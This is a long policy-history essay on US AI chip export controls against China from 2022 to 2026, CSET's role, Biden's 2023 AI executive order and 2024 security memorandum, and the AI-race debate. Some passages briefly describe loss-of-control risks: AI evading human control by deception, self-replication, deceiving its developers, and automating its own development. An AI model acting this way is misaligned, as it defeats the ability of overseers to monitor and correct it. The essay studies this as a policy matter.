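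| Allies | Act with the Dutch and Japanese | Align policy with the Dutch and Japanese | Act first, keep negotiating |

BIS kept the central idea of restricting equipment. Its threshold for logic chips is close to Khan's 16-nanometer option. The Commission's proposal to withhold all ArF immersion machines would have affected factories making older chips, so BIS was more restrained here. But the commissioners had started with photolithography machines, which came from the Netherlands and Japan, whereas BIS restricted all the equipment it could, including the many other tools that American companies sold.

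Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research said the restrictions made it harder to compete with foreign rivals, which was the reason Khan had given in warning against broad controls by the United States alone. The companies may have lost less than they feared. One person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that they persuaded officials to keep the controls targeted and went on doing "a ton of business in China".

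The biggest change was to AI chips. Khan and Flynn had wanted companies to keep selling chips to peaceful Chinese customers, but BIS gave up trying to distinguish those customers from dangerous ones. When explaining the limits on American workers, it argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell what an item was for. The commissioners had also doubted whether buyers' promises were reliable, but had still been willing to let companies sell AI chips on the basis of those promises.

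The controls kept part of Khan and Flynn's idea, because the two tests covered only very fast chips with very fast links. Chinese companies could still import most of the ordinary chips they used.

### The deal with Japan and the Netherlands

Estevez said that the United States had been willing to act alone as a "down payment" and to show its allies that it had "skin in the game". Khan had used the same expression to make the same argument in January 2021, but it's a common phrase and Estevez may not have got it from him.

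The argument held up fairly well. Talks moved faster after October. In January 2023, Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House and gave them three arrows stitched together on white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month, both governments had agreed to impose controls.

There were probably other reasons besides Washington's example. Kazuto Suzuki, who teaches technology policy at the University of Tokyo, said Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but added that his government could accept losing sales in China but not a conflict with the United States. Someone familiar with later negotiations said Raimondo was very willing to threaten the allies to get more from them.

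Both countries' controls remained weaker than the American ones. The three governments disagreed about which companies and tools to restrict and about whether engineers could keep servicing machines in China. Servicing mattered because, as Khan and Flynn had calculated, factories would lose capacity only as their existing machines wore out.

### Official reasons and other motives

BIS gave two main reasons for the rule: military modernization and human rights. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems, and that AI surveillance tools were tracking Chinese citizens. It also noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

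The law influenced this choice of reasons. BIS could restrict the work of Americans abroad only if the work might support certain activities, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. To use that power against chip factories, it had to connect advanced chips with such weapons. It did so partly by citing an intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The reasons may have been sincere, but officials with different concerns would have had to give much the same reasons.

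The way the threshold is calculated is better evidence that BIS was thinking about AI. Scientists usually run weapons simulations with 64-bit numbers, and the A100's score for 64-bit calculations is 1,248, far below the limit. The chip exceeded the limit because of its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, which matter most for AI. BIS also noted that China already had supercomputers built partly with American processors, and that it believed China was using them for nuclear weapons work. If BIS had wanted only to slow that work, it could have relied on the supercomputer control.

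Sullivan's September speech shows that he also wanted a technological lead for its own sake, or at least for more than the uses BIS listed. He gave the speech before the rule came out, so hindsight can't have influenced it. In 2025 he told The Wire China that frontier AI (the most capable systems) would bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages that America should never give up to China.

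BIS did not mention accidents, loss of control, or any danger that China might be first to build AI that could improve itself or match human abilities in general. An official worried about a Chinese lead in general AI could still have supported the rule, since the chips that train military software can also train the most general models. Buchanan had come to government impressed by evidence that AI kept improving as developers used more compute, and someone who believed this would expect chips to matter even more for future systems than for those of 2022.

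Sullivan later said on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, that the Biden administration had tried to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from turning into conflict. He thought this could work even after very powerful AI arrived. The remark shows that he had considered such systems by the time of the interview, but not that they were his reason for restricting chips in 2022.

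Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, dismissed the military explanation as "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that the Chinese military would get the chips it needed anyway and that the controls were really about commercial competition. He is probably right that a military could find enough chips for a few projects. Smuggling enough for a country's whole AI industry would be harder, though, and armies often depend on what their civilian industry can do. Ball did not help make the 2022 rule, so his claim is a judgment of the policy, not testimony about why officials chose it.

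### Did CSET direct the policy?

Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission were the two most influential outside institutions studying such controls. He is well placed to judge, and the order of events is consistent with his account. CSET researchers published their arguments in 2020 and early 2021, joined the White House soon afterward and worked on a rule that resembled their proposals. Much of the policy was older than CSET's work on it, so it would go too far to say that CSET directed it.

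Trump's officials had put Huawei on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch to withhold an EUV machine before Khan and Flynn made their case for wider controls in April 2020. The Trump administration also used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei and put SMIC on the Entity List. Christopher McGuire, who worked for the Commission before joining the NSC staff, said he and his colleagues had noticed the chokepoint, and the Trump administration had shown that the government had the tools to exploit it. His account seems to divide the credit for the equipment controls fairly.

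The wording of the rule is only weak evidence of CSET's influence. BIS adopted presumptive denial, which Khan had recommended, but it had long applied this policy to particular companies. BIS also set a cutoff near one of Khan's, but that cutoff marks a change in how engineers build transistors, and government specialists could have chosen it for that reason. The chip threshold has no obvious source in CSET's proposals.

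Access is much better evidence of CSET's influence. Chhabra brought the departments together, and Khan helped design the controls. Few people outside the industry knew as much as Khan about chipmaking equipment, and the government would have had trouble writing a detailed rule without someone like him. But his career also shows why it is risky to treat the rule as CSET research put into practice. In 2020 he argued for continuing to sell chips to commercial users in China, but two years later he helped cut those users off from the fastest ones. Either he had changed his mind or he was carrying out others' decision.

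Nobody from CSET had the authority to impose the controls. Biden approved them, Sullivan backed them, and BIS issued them under Estevez and Raimondo. For the measures against the 28 organizations, BIS also needed the agreement of an interdepartmental committee that included State, Defense and Energy. Any of these people could have stopped or weakened the plan, and none of the most senior had worked at CSET. Sullivan also did more than back the controls. He announced the new goal and came up with the idea of using the same tool on Russia.

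Congress probably did more to sustain the policy than to start it. It had given BIS its legal powers in 2018, and Estevez faced questions about China at the hearings in July 2022. Both parties later welcomed the controls, and Republicans asked for more. But the best-known example of this pressure did not come until 2023, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Michael McCaul, published a report accusing BIS of favoring companies over national security.

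Without anyone from CSET, the Biden administration would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment, because the previous administration had begun to do so and the Commission had recommended further restrictions. It might have acted later and with cruder rules. It is less certain that it would have imposed the near-total ban on top AI chips. Trump had restricted chip sales to particular companies, and neither CSET nor the Commission had publicly proposed a ban covering all of China. If the former CSET researchers changed the outcome, they most likely did so on the chip ban, by convincing their superiors that compute was important enough to justify a step that their own published work had avoided. No published document shows who first suggested the ban.

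### The controls after 2022

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updated the controls with two rules, one on chipmaking equipment and one on advanced computing, for which it had studied public comments. The update banned Nvidia's A800 and its H800, a similar version of the H100, and extended the restrictions to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. Fortune (2023) had described Nvidia's response to the 2022 controls as tweaking and relabeling its chips. After the update, Nvidia needed a new product for China.

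Nvidia's revenue in China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, though China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment from anywhere in the world. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that the best Chinese chips were then about five years behind the leaders and that the administration was considering limits on AI chip sales to countries other than China.

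Officials feared that Chinese companies were getting chips through places such as the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system for controlling chip sales. It limited how much computing power companies could build in a large middle group of countries.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that parts of the rule were less dramatic than they looked, because most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States, but expected it to lead companies to build more of their data centers there. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, who had worked on it at the Defense Department, acknowledged that if American chips spread widely, more of them would reach China, but if Washington restricted them, Chinese companies might eventually supply the markets that American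 companies couldn't.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the diffusion rule. It left the controls on China in place but began using them to bargain. In August it reversed its own ban on selling China two less powerful AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Gordon (2025) wrote in *U.S.-China chip war* that the deal redefined American export policy.

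Trump also said he might allow a weakened version of a much newer Nvidia chip, the B300. Khan replied that selling unlimited numbers of it would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for the weaker chips by buying more of them. By then the administration had closed the NSC directorate where he had worked on the rule.

By January 2026 the government had reversed its position on AI chips, and sales of advanced chips to China were resuming, according to CSET's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026). This notice is about a WIRED article for which the magazine interviewed a CSET researcher.

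## Catastrophic risk in White House AI policy, 2021 to 2025

The Biden administration's first major document on AI, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dealt with discrimination, privacy and other harms that AI was already causing, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. OSTP published it in October 2022, three days before BIS announced the chip controls, and it was not binding. A year later, Biden ordered AI companies to report any tests of whether their models could help make biological weapons or copy themselves.

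Misuse, accidents and loss of control need different remedies. An accident is a failure nobody wanted, such as a warning system mistaking a flock of birds for missiles. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't correct or stop it. A company can reduce misuse by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, but this offers little protection from a model that deceives the company.

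### The reporting duty in the 2023 executive order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Most of the order concerns subjects other than catastrophic risk, including workers, consumers, civil rights, privacy and immigration. Biden's list of the harms of irresponsible AI begins with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation and ends with risks to national security.

The strongest measure against catastrophic risk is in section 4.2, where Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". He defined these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,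 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses.

A company with such a model, or plans for one, had to tell the government about:

- its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack
- who held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy) and how they were secured
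- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

Until the government wrote testing standards, companies had to report any AI tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-replication.

Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be dangerous, so Biden set temporary thresholds based on compute and let Commerce change them later. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips about a year at their full 16-bit speed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, which the same chips could complete in about nine hours. Biden did not explain the lower threshold, but he probably chose it because a specialized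 biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a model trained on text.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, enough in theory to train a model requiring 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defense. His stated purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for defense and critical infrastructure. As with the chip rule, officials had to give a reason that fit the law they used, so the phrase is poor evidence of what worried them most. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, criticized using the act to regulate AI.

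Companies had to report their test results, but Biden did not make them run any particular test, apply for a license or wait for approval before releasing a model. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Biden also took several steps against biological misuse. He asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make weapons, and the Pentagon to commission a study from the National Academies. He also asked OSTP to write a framework under which sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA would check customers' orders. The framework was voluntary for sellers, but agencies had to require the life scientists they funded to buy only from sellers that followed it.

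### RAND's part in the order

When Biden signed the order, Matheny had been out of the White House for sixteen months and was running RAND, which was also working on AI risk. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study potential risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Politico reported that Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion.

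Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, was promoting a plan to license advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He asked one group of recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND told Politico that Alstott wanted this because the plan was unfinished. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post.

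In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had also helped shape Biden's order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a summary of that story, called RAND's role in the drafting "critical" and linked it to the reporting requirements. Matheny had reportedly said that RAND's analyses informed the order. RAND's spokesman replied that the organization exists to do research and share it.

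Matheny's remark is the best evidence that someone from CSET influenced this order, though he was no longer at CSET or in government. It is hard to know how much influence it implies, because an analysis can inform an order by supplying the wording of a clause or by giving officials a little more confidence in something they had already decided. Matheny was also speaking as the head of an organization that wants its research to matter.

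The order requires much less than Matheny and Alstott had recommended to Congress. They wanted companies to need permission for some work on advanced AI, but Biden only required companies to provide information. He may have had no choice, since a licensing system would probably have needed a new law. RAND could therefore have supplied much of section 4.2 without getting the policy it preferred.

Officials were hearing the same warnings from other people in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a public letter about the "risk of extinction from AI", which people at leading AI companies signed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for licensing. Some of these sources were connected through Open Philanthropy, which had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million and OpenAI $30 million. Even so, the White House could learn without RAND that some AI developers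 feared their own products.

Politico also quoted critics who thought the warnings distracted Washington from present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Biden's order covers both, and its passages on discrimination, workers and privacy are much longer than the one on AI evading human control.

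Buchanan had been special adviser for AI for four months when Biden signed the order, so he almost certainly worked on it. The order doesn't name its drafters, and no released draft shows which clauses he wrote. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, who had not worked at CSET, outranked Buchanan and led the White House's work on AI.

### The 2024 national security memorandum

Biden had mostly left military and intelligence uses of AI out of the order. He told Sullivan and Reed to oversee a separate memorandum on those uses and to submit a proposal within 270 days, by late July 2024. He signed the memorandum on October 24, twelve days before the presidential election. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

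The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, had two main aims. Sullivan called it a strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks" of AI, as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. In the memorandum, Biden justified both aims by warning that the United States could lose ground to its rivals if it failed to adopt AI quickly or to make American AI safe.

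For testing, he relied on the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the 2023 order. The institute was to ask companies to let it test at least two frontier models before release. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the creation of other models with such abilities. The last two tests are relevant to loss of control, and the last also reflects the worry that AI might speed up its own development.

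Companies could refuse these tests, but the institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By December 2024 it had published results for a model from each.

Biden gave government agencies firmer instructions. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had 120 days to try to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and 180 days to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model. It also had to work with other agencies to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

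Biden left office 88 days after signing, so all of these deadlines fell under his successor. Starting earlier would have helped, but officials could not have known in July who would win the election.

The limits on the government's own use of AI were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which the NSC's Deputies Committee had to approve. It prohibited nine types of use, most of them to protect people's rights. Agencies could not use AI to track someone solely for exercising free speech, for example, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervisors.

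One prohibition in the framework directly concerned catastrophe. Agencies could not "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This repeated a policy the Pentagon had stated in its 2022 nuclear review.

The White House also listed "high-impact" uses of AI that agencies could adopt only with safeguards. These included work on biological or nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon by accident, and malicious software that allowed AI to rewrite code or spread without human oversight. An agency had to test such a system in realistic conditions and reject it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. The agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards, but only in writing, and had to review each waiver at least once a year, according to Breaking Defense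 (2024). Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon directive.

Much of the memorandum is about using more AI. Biden told defense and intelligence officials to set up a group on AI purchasing within 30 days, make contracts easier for companies new to government work, and speed up approval of AI systems on secret networks. He also asked agencies to bring in foreign AI experts faster and simplify permits for data centers and power lines. These instructions did not conflict with the safeguards, according to the Commission's reasoning about trust.

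The NSC prepared the memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Chhabra and Buchanan were probably both heavily involved. The memorandum's emphasis on compute fits what Buchanan and Khan had argued at CSET. But by 2024 most people working on AI policy accepted that compute mattered, and the institutions that did most of the testing had no special connection to CSET.

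### The talks in Geneva

In the 2023 order, Biden promised to promote AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". When he and Xi met in California that November, they agreed to start government talks on AI, and American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024.

Chhabra led the American side with Seth Center, the main writer of the Commission's report. Someone from CSET was more visibly in charge here than in any other part of Biden's risk policy. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation.

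The meeting produced no joint statement, and the governments published separate summaries. The Americans said they had discussed how each country approached AI safety and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

Chhabra was in an awkward position because China used the meeting to complain about the chip controls he had worked on. A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether Washington wanted to reduce a shared danger or to find out how far China's AI had progressed. But the dispute would have remained even if Washington had sent someone less involved in the controls, and Chhabra at least had the standing to speak for the White House.

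The United States and China cooperated a little at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and in July the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries benefit from the technology. Neither resolution was binding. They did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military AI prudently. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, described this as part of a broader agreement on the need to address AI's risks.

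In 2021 the Commission had recommended seeking such a commitment, but China had been reluctant to join similar statements. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a statement on military AI at a summit in South Korea. According to the Future of Life Institute, they included the United States, Britain and France, but not China or Russia.

The statement covered less than the American framework. Biden's officials had required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as for the decision itself. Biden and Xi agreed to require a human only for the decision. A country could keep that promise and still let an AI system judge whether an attack was under way, leaving its leader a few minutes to accept or reject the conclusion and perhaps no good way to tell if it was wrong.

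The leaders also provided no means of checking compliance, and it's hard to imagine one, since neither side would let the other inspect the software in its nuclear command system. In March 2025 SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, found that no governance framework dealt specifically with AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing efforts had focused on human control of nuclear decisions. It wanted governments to look beyond that principle. Still, the pledge gave later officials a starting point.

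The public record does not show who proposed the 2024 statement. Chhabra's meeting in Geneva may have helped lead to it, but it is just as possible that senior diplomats on both sides wanted an easy agreement for the presidents' last meeting.

### How much of this was binding

The 2023 order bound companies through the Defense Production Act. The memorandum and its framework bound federal agencies but created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The statement with Xi was a political promise.

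| Danger | Duties on companies | Duties on agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Report any tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Develop classified tests; require funded scientists to buy DNA from sellers that screen orders |
| Accident | Report what they had done to meet safety objectives | Test high-impact systems before use; keep people in nuclear decisions |
| Loss of control | Report any tests for self-replication | Seek voluntary tests of models' ability to act alone |

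All three dangers therefore appeared in binding text. Biden went furthest on misuse, for which the most institutions already existed, including weapons laboratories and biosecurity programs. The provisions on accidents mainly covered the government's use of its own systems. The legal definition of a dangerous model and the reporting duty both included loss of control, which was more than the Commission had proposed. But a company that found its model could evade oversight only had to tell the government and could continue its work.

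### What officials have said about general AI

Former officials have expressed more worry than these modest duties might suggest. In March 2025 Buchanan told Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" but thought it would fit them. Sullivan told Axios in his last days in office that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe.

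The people who made these statements had left or were about to leave, and having foreseen a big change can help an official's reputation. The memorandum is better evidence because Biden signed it while he could still act. In it, the White House said that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating" and that AI might continue to become more powerful and general-purpose. The test for models that could automate the development of other models also makes little sense unless someone in the government took that possibility seriously.

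Officials who expected such systems within years still settled for voluntary tests. They may have had no legal power to require more, and Congress had not given them any. They also feared slowing American companies. The most worried officials, perhaps including Buchanan, may not have persuaded everyone else. The public documents don't show which of these reasons mattered most.

### What survived after January 2025

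Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, according to a note to the U.S. Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The revocation ended the companies' duty to report on large models.

The Trump administration kept some of the work on misuse. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and for screening of synthetic DNA orders. But the plan's main theme was winning a race with China by removing regulations, as *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes.

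The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including unreleased ones, and had new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Fortune (2026). The government was therefore testing far more models than Biden had asked for in 2024, though the tests were still voluntary.

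The administration considered going further in 2026, after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, floated a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and others in the White House objected.

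Trump signed a milder measure on June 2, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to Defense One (2026), he encouraged companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline, and forbade agencies to require licenses or advance approval. Matheny and Alstott had wanted licensing three years earlier.

The NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that CAISI has no role in the order and that the Commerce Department declined to explain why. Klare read the order as a sign that the administration had become more cautious, while CSIS concluded that supporters of rapid AI development were still in charge. The ban on licensing favors CSIS's view, although the administration's request to see the models early suggests it had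 some interest in the risks.

Biden's national security memorandum outlasted his order. Trump left it formally in force for more than sixteen months, then rescinded it "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The associated guidance almost certainly includes the framework that listed prohibited uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

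Trump told agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure no company could disable or alter a system the military relied on. The second demand followed a dispute in which Anthropic had tried to keep the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He also required military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. That requirement could help guard against loss of control as well as interference by a supplier.

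The new memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship but has no equivalent to the old list of prohibited and high-impact uses, an omission that EPIC criticized. Trump gave officials until early September 2026 to write a new policy for AI on national security systems and to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

The nuclear prohibition disappeared along with the framework. But Congress had already declared it American policy, in the defense authorization act that Biden signed in December 2024, that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

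## Whether the aim of staying ahead of China helped or hurt AI safety

In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned that AI could "spawn new threats" without safeguards and said that America, not China, had to lead its development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea of an AI arms race, quotes both remarks. Supporters of Biden's approach think an American lead makes AI safer, while critics think that chasing a lead makes both countries less careful.

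### The argument in five premises

Supporters seldom set out the whole argument. It needs five premises:

1. **AI may decide which countries are powerful.** Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Biden's NSC staff and now works for Anthropic, expected "transformative capabilities over the next three years" when he recorded ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025.
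2. **The leading country can set safety rules for the rest.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.
3. **A lead gives the leader time to be careful.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to saying this in an essay of September 2026. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes his proposals for keeping China behind as part of a wider case for slowing AI development everywhere.
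4. **Controls on compute preserve the lead.** Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor Washington could control.
5. **The leader will spend its time on caution.** Biden's address implied this, since he wanted safeguards and leadership together, but he did not explain why a leader would choose to be careful.

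Setting rules and gaining time are separate benefits of a lead, so the argument that staying ahead of China helps AI safety can hold with only one of them. It fails if controls don't preserve the lead, or if the leader uses it for something other than safety.

### Chhabra's case after leaving office

Chhabra defends keeping a lead over China mostly on military and economic grounds. He told ChinaTalk that the United States and China were competing to build the best models, to get other countries to adopt them, and to use them in their own economies and armed forces. He said Chinese technology companies already served their country's security agencies and would obviously offer them AI too.

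Chhabra also defended Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" on historical grounds. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to Chhabra, they never aimed to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. That idea caught on after the Soviet Union collapsed, when America had no major rival planning to fight it. By his account, Biden's staff returned to an older rule when they dropped the two-generation target.

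The discussion of safety in the interview was mainly about misuse. Anthropic had worked with the agency that oversees American nuclear weapons on filters to stop people from using its models to build them, and Chhabra hoped other developers would adopt similar filters. He did not argue that a lead over China would give American companies time to be careful.

In his testimony that December, Chhabra said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect America's lead, although he had run much of the policy himself. His employer, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls. But he held similar views at CSET before Anthropic existed, so his job there doesn't explain them.

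### Whether talk of a race creates one

A year before CSET opened, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised the best-known objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that even talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety, and could make conflict more likely. If Chinese leaders hear that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate the world, they have a reason to hurry, and Americans who see this have a reason to go faster too. Officials who talk about the need for a lead may therefore shrink it, even if they want the lead so they can be careful.

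Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in such a race: a rival might overtake the United States, the two countries might go to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They connect the danger of war to the belief that AI is decisive. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might think they would win. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI might also act rashly in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

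Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts doubt AI will be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters much. Chhabra thinks the chance is high enough to plan for. He told ChinaTalk that people should discount forecasts of transformative AI, but that a 60 or 70 percent likelihood would have large consequences for national strategy.

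Transformer reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if people act on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a similar argument that the strongest versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and that the real race is mostly between American companies. If so, a national lead gives those companies little time, because they still have to compete with each other.

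According to Transformer, the Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention general AI, and in the five-year plan released in March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government has also made no concerted effort to combine the country's computing power in one program. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build general AI.

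The article's author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the research behind it, so the two are not independent sources. The magazine discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation has therefore funded both CSET's research on China's chip industry and a magazine that attacks the idea of a race.

If China is not racing toward general AI, American officials have exaggerated the threat, but years of American race talk have also not started the race that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to reach superintelligence first. American rhetoric did not start the rivalry either, since American fears took hold after China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The objection is a reasonable warning about what China may do, but its supporters have better evidence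 of race talk's effects in the United States.

### How much time the controls buy

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many of them. Both figures are rough estimates from 2025, for which he cited testimony that June by two Trump administration officials. Together they imply roughly 400 times as much new computing power. He considered chips China's one serious weakness, since China had plenty of engineers and in 2024 had added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States.

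Chinese models are far closer to American ones than one would expect from those numbers. In September 2026 KPBS described them as often cheaper than American models and, by some measures, just as capable. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained that summer that Chinese competitors were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. The FBI and two other American agencies made a similar accusation in September. China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said many companies used the technique.

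If competitors can copy a new model quickly, a huge advantage in computing power may allow only a short pause. A related criticism, published in Lawfare, is that AI knowledge leaks and the competition has no finish line. If so, a leader would never reach a point where it could safely slow down. Supporters can reply that competitors must wait for a model before they can copy it, and that leaks are a reason to tighten security. Amodei, whose company would benefit from his measures, predicted that they would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

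Critics also argue that controls push China to build its own chips. Chhabra largely accepts that China will do so, and told ChinaTalk there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping it, but he didn't blame himself or the 2022 controls. In his view, Beijing decided that relying on American technology was too risky when the first Trump administration acted against the telecom companies ZTE and Huawei. In other industries, too, China had bought a technology until it could make its own and then pushed out the foreign supplier. Chhabra judged the controls by how far China would have got by now with unrestricted chips. He thought the race would be much closer, which is plausible but impossible to check.

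This is a large change from the argument CSET published in 2020. Khan and Flynn had hoped to keep China dependent on foreign chips, and Chhabra now says such dependence rarely lasts. Opponents of the controls have taken up part of the old argument. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Even Raimondo, whose department issued the controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" in December 2024, according to The Wire China.

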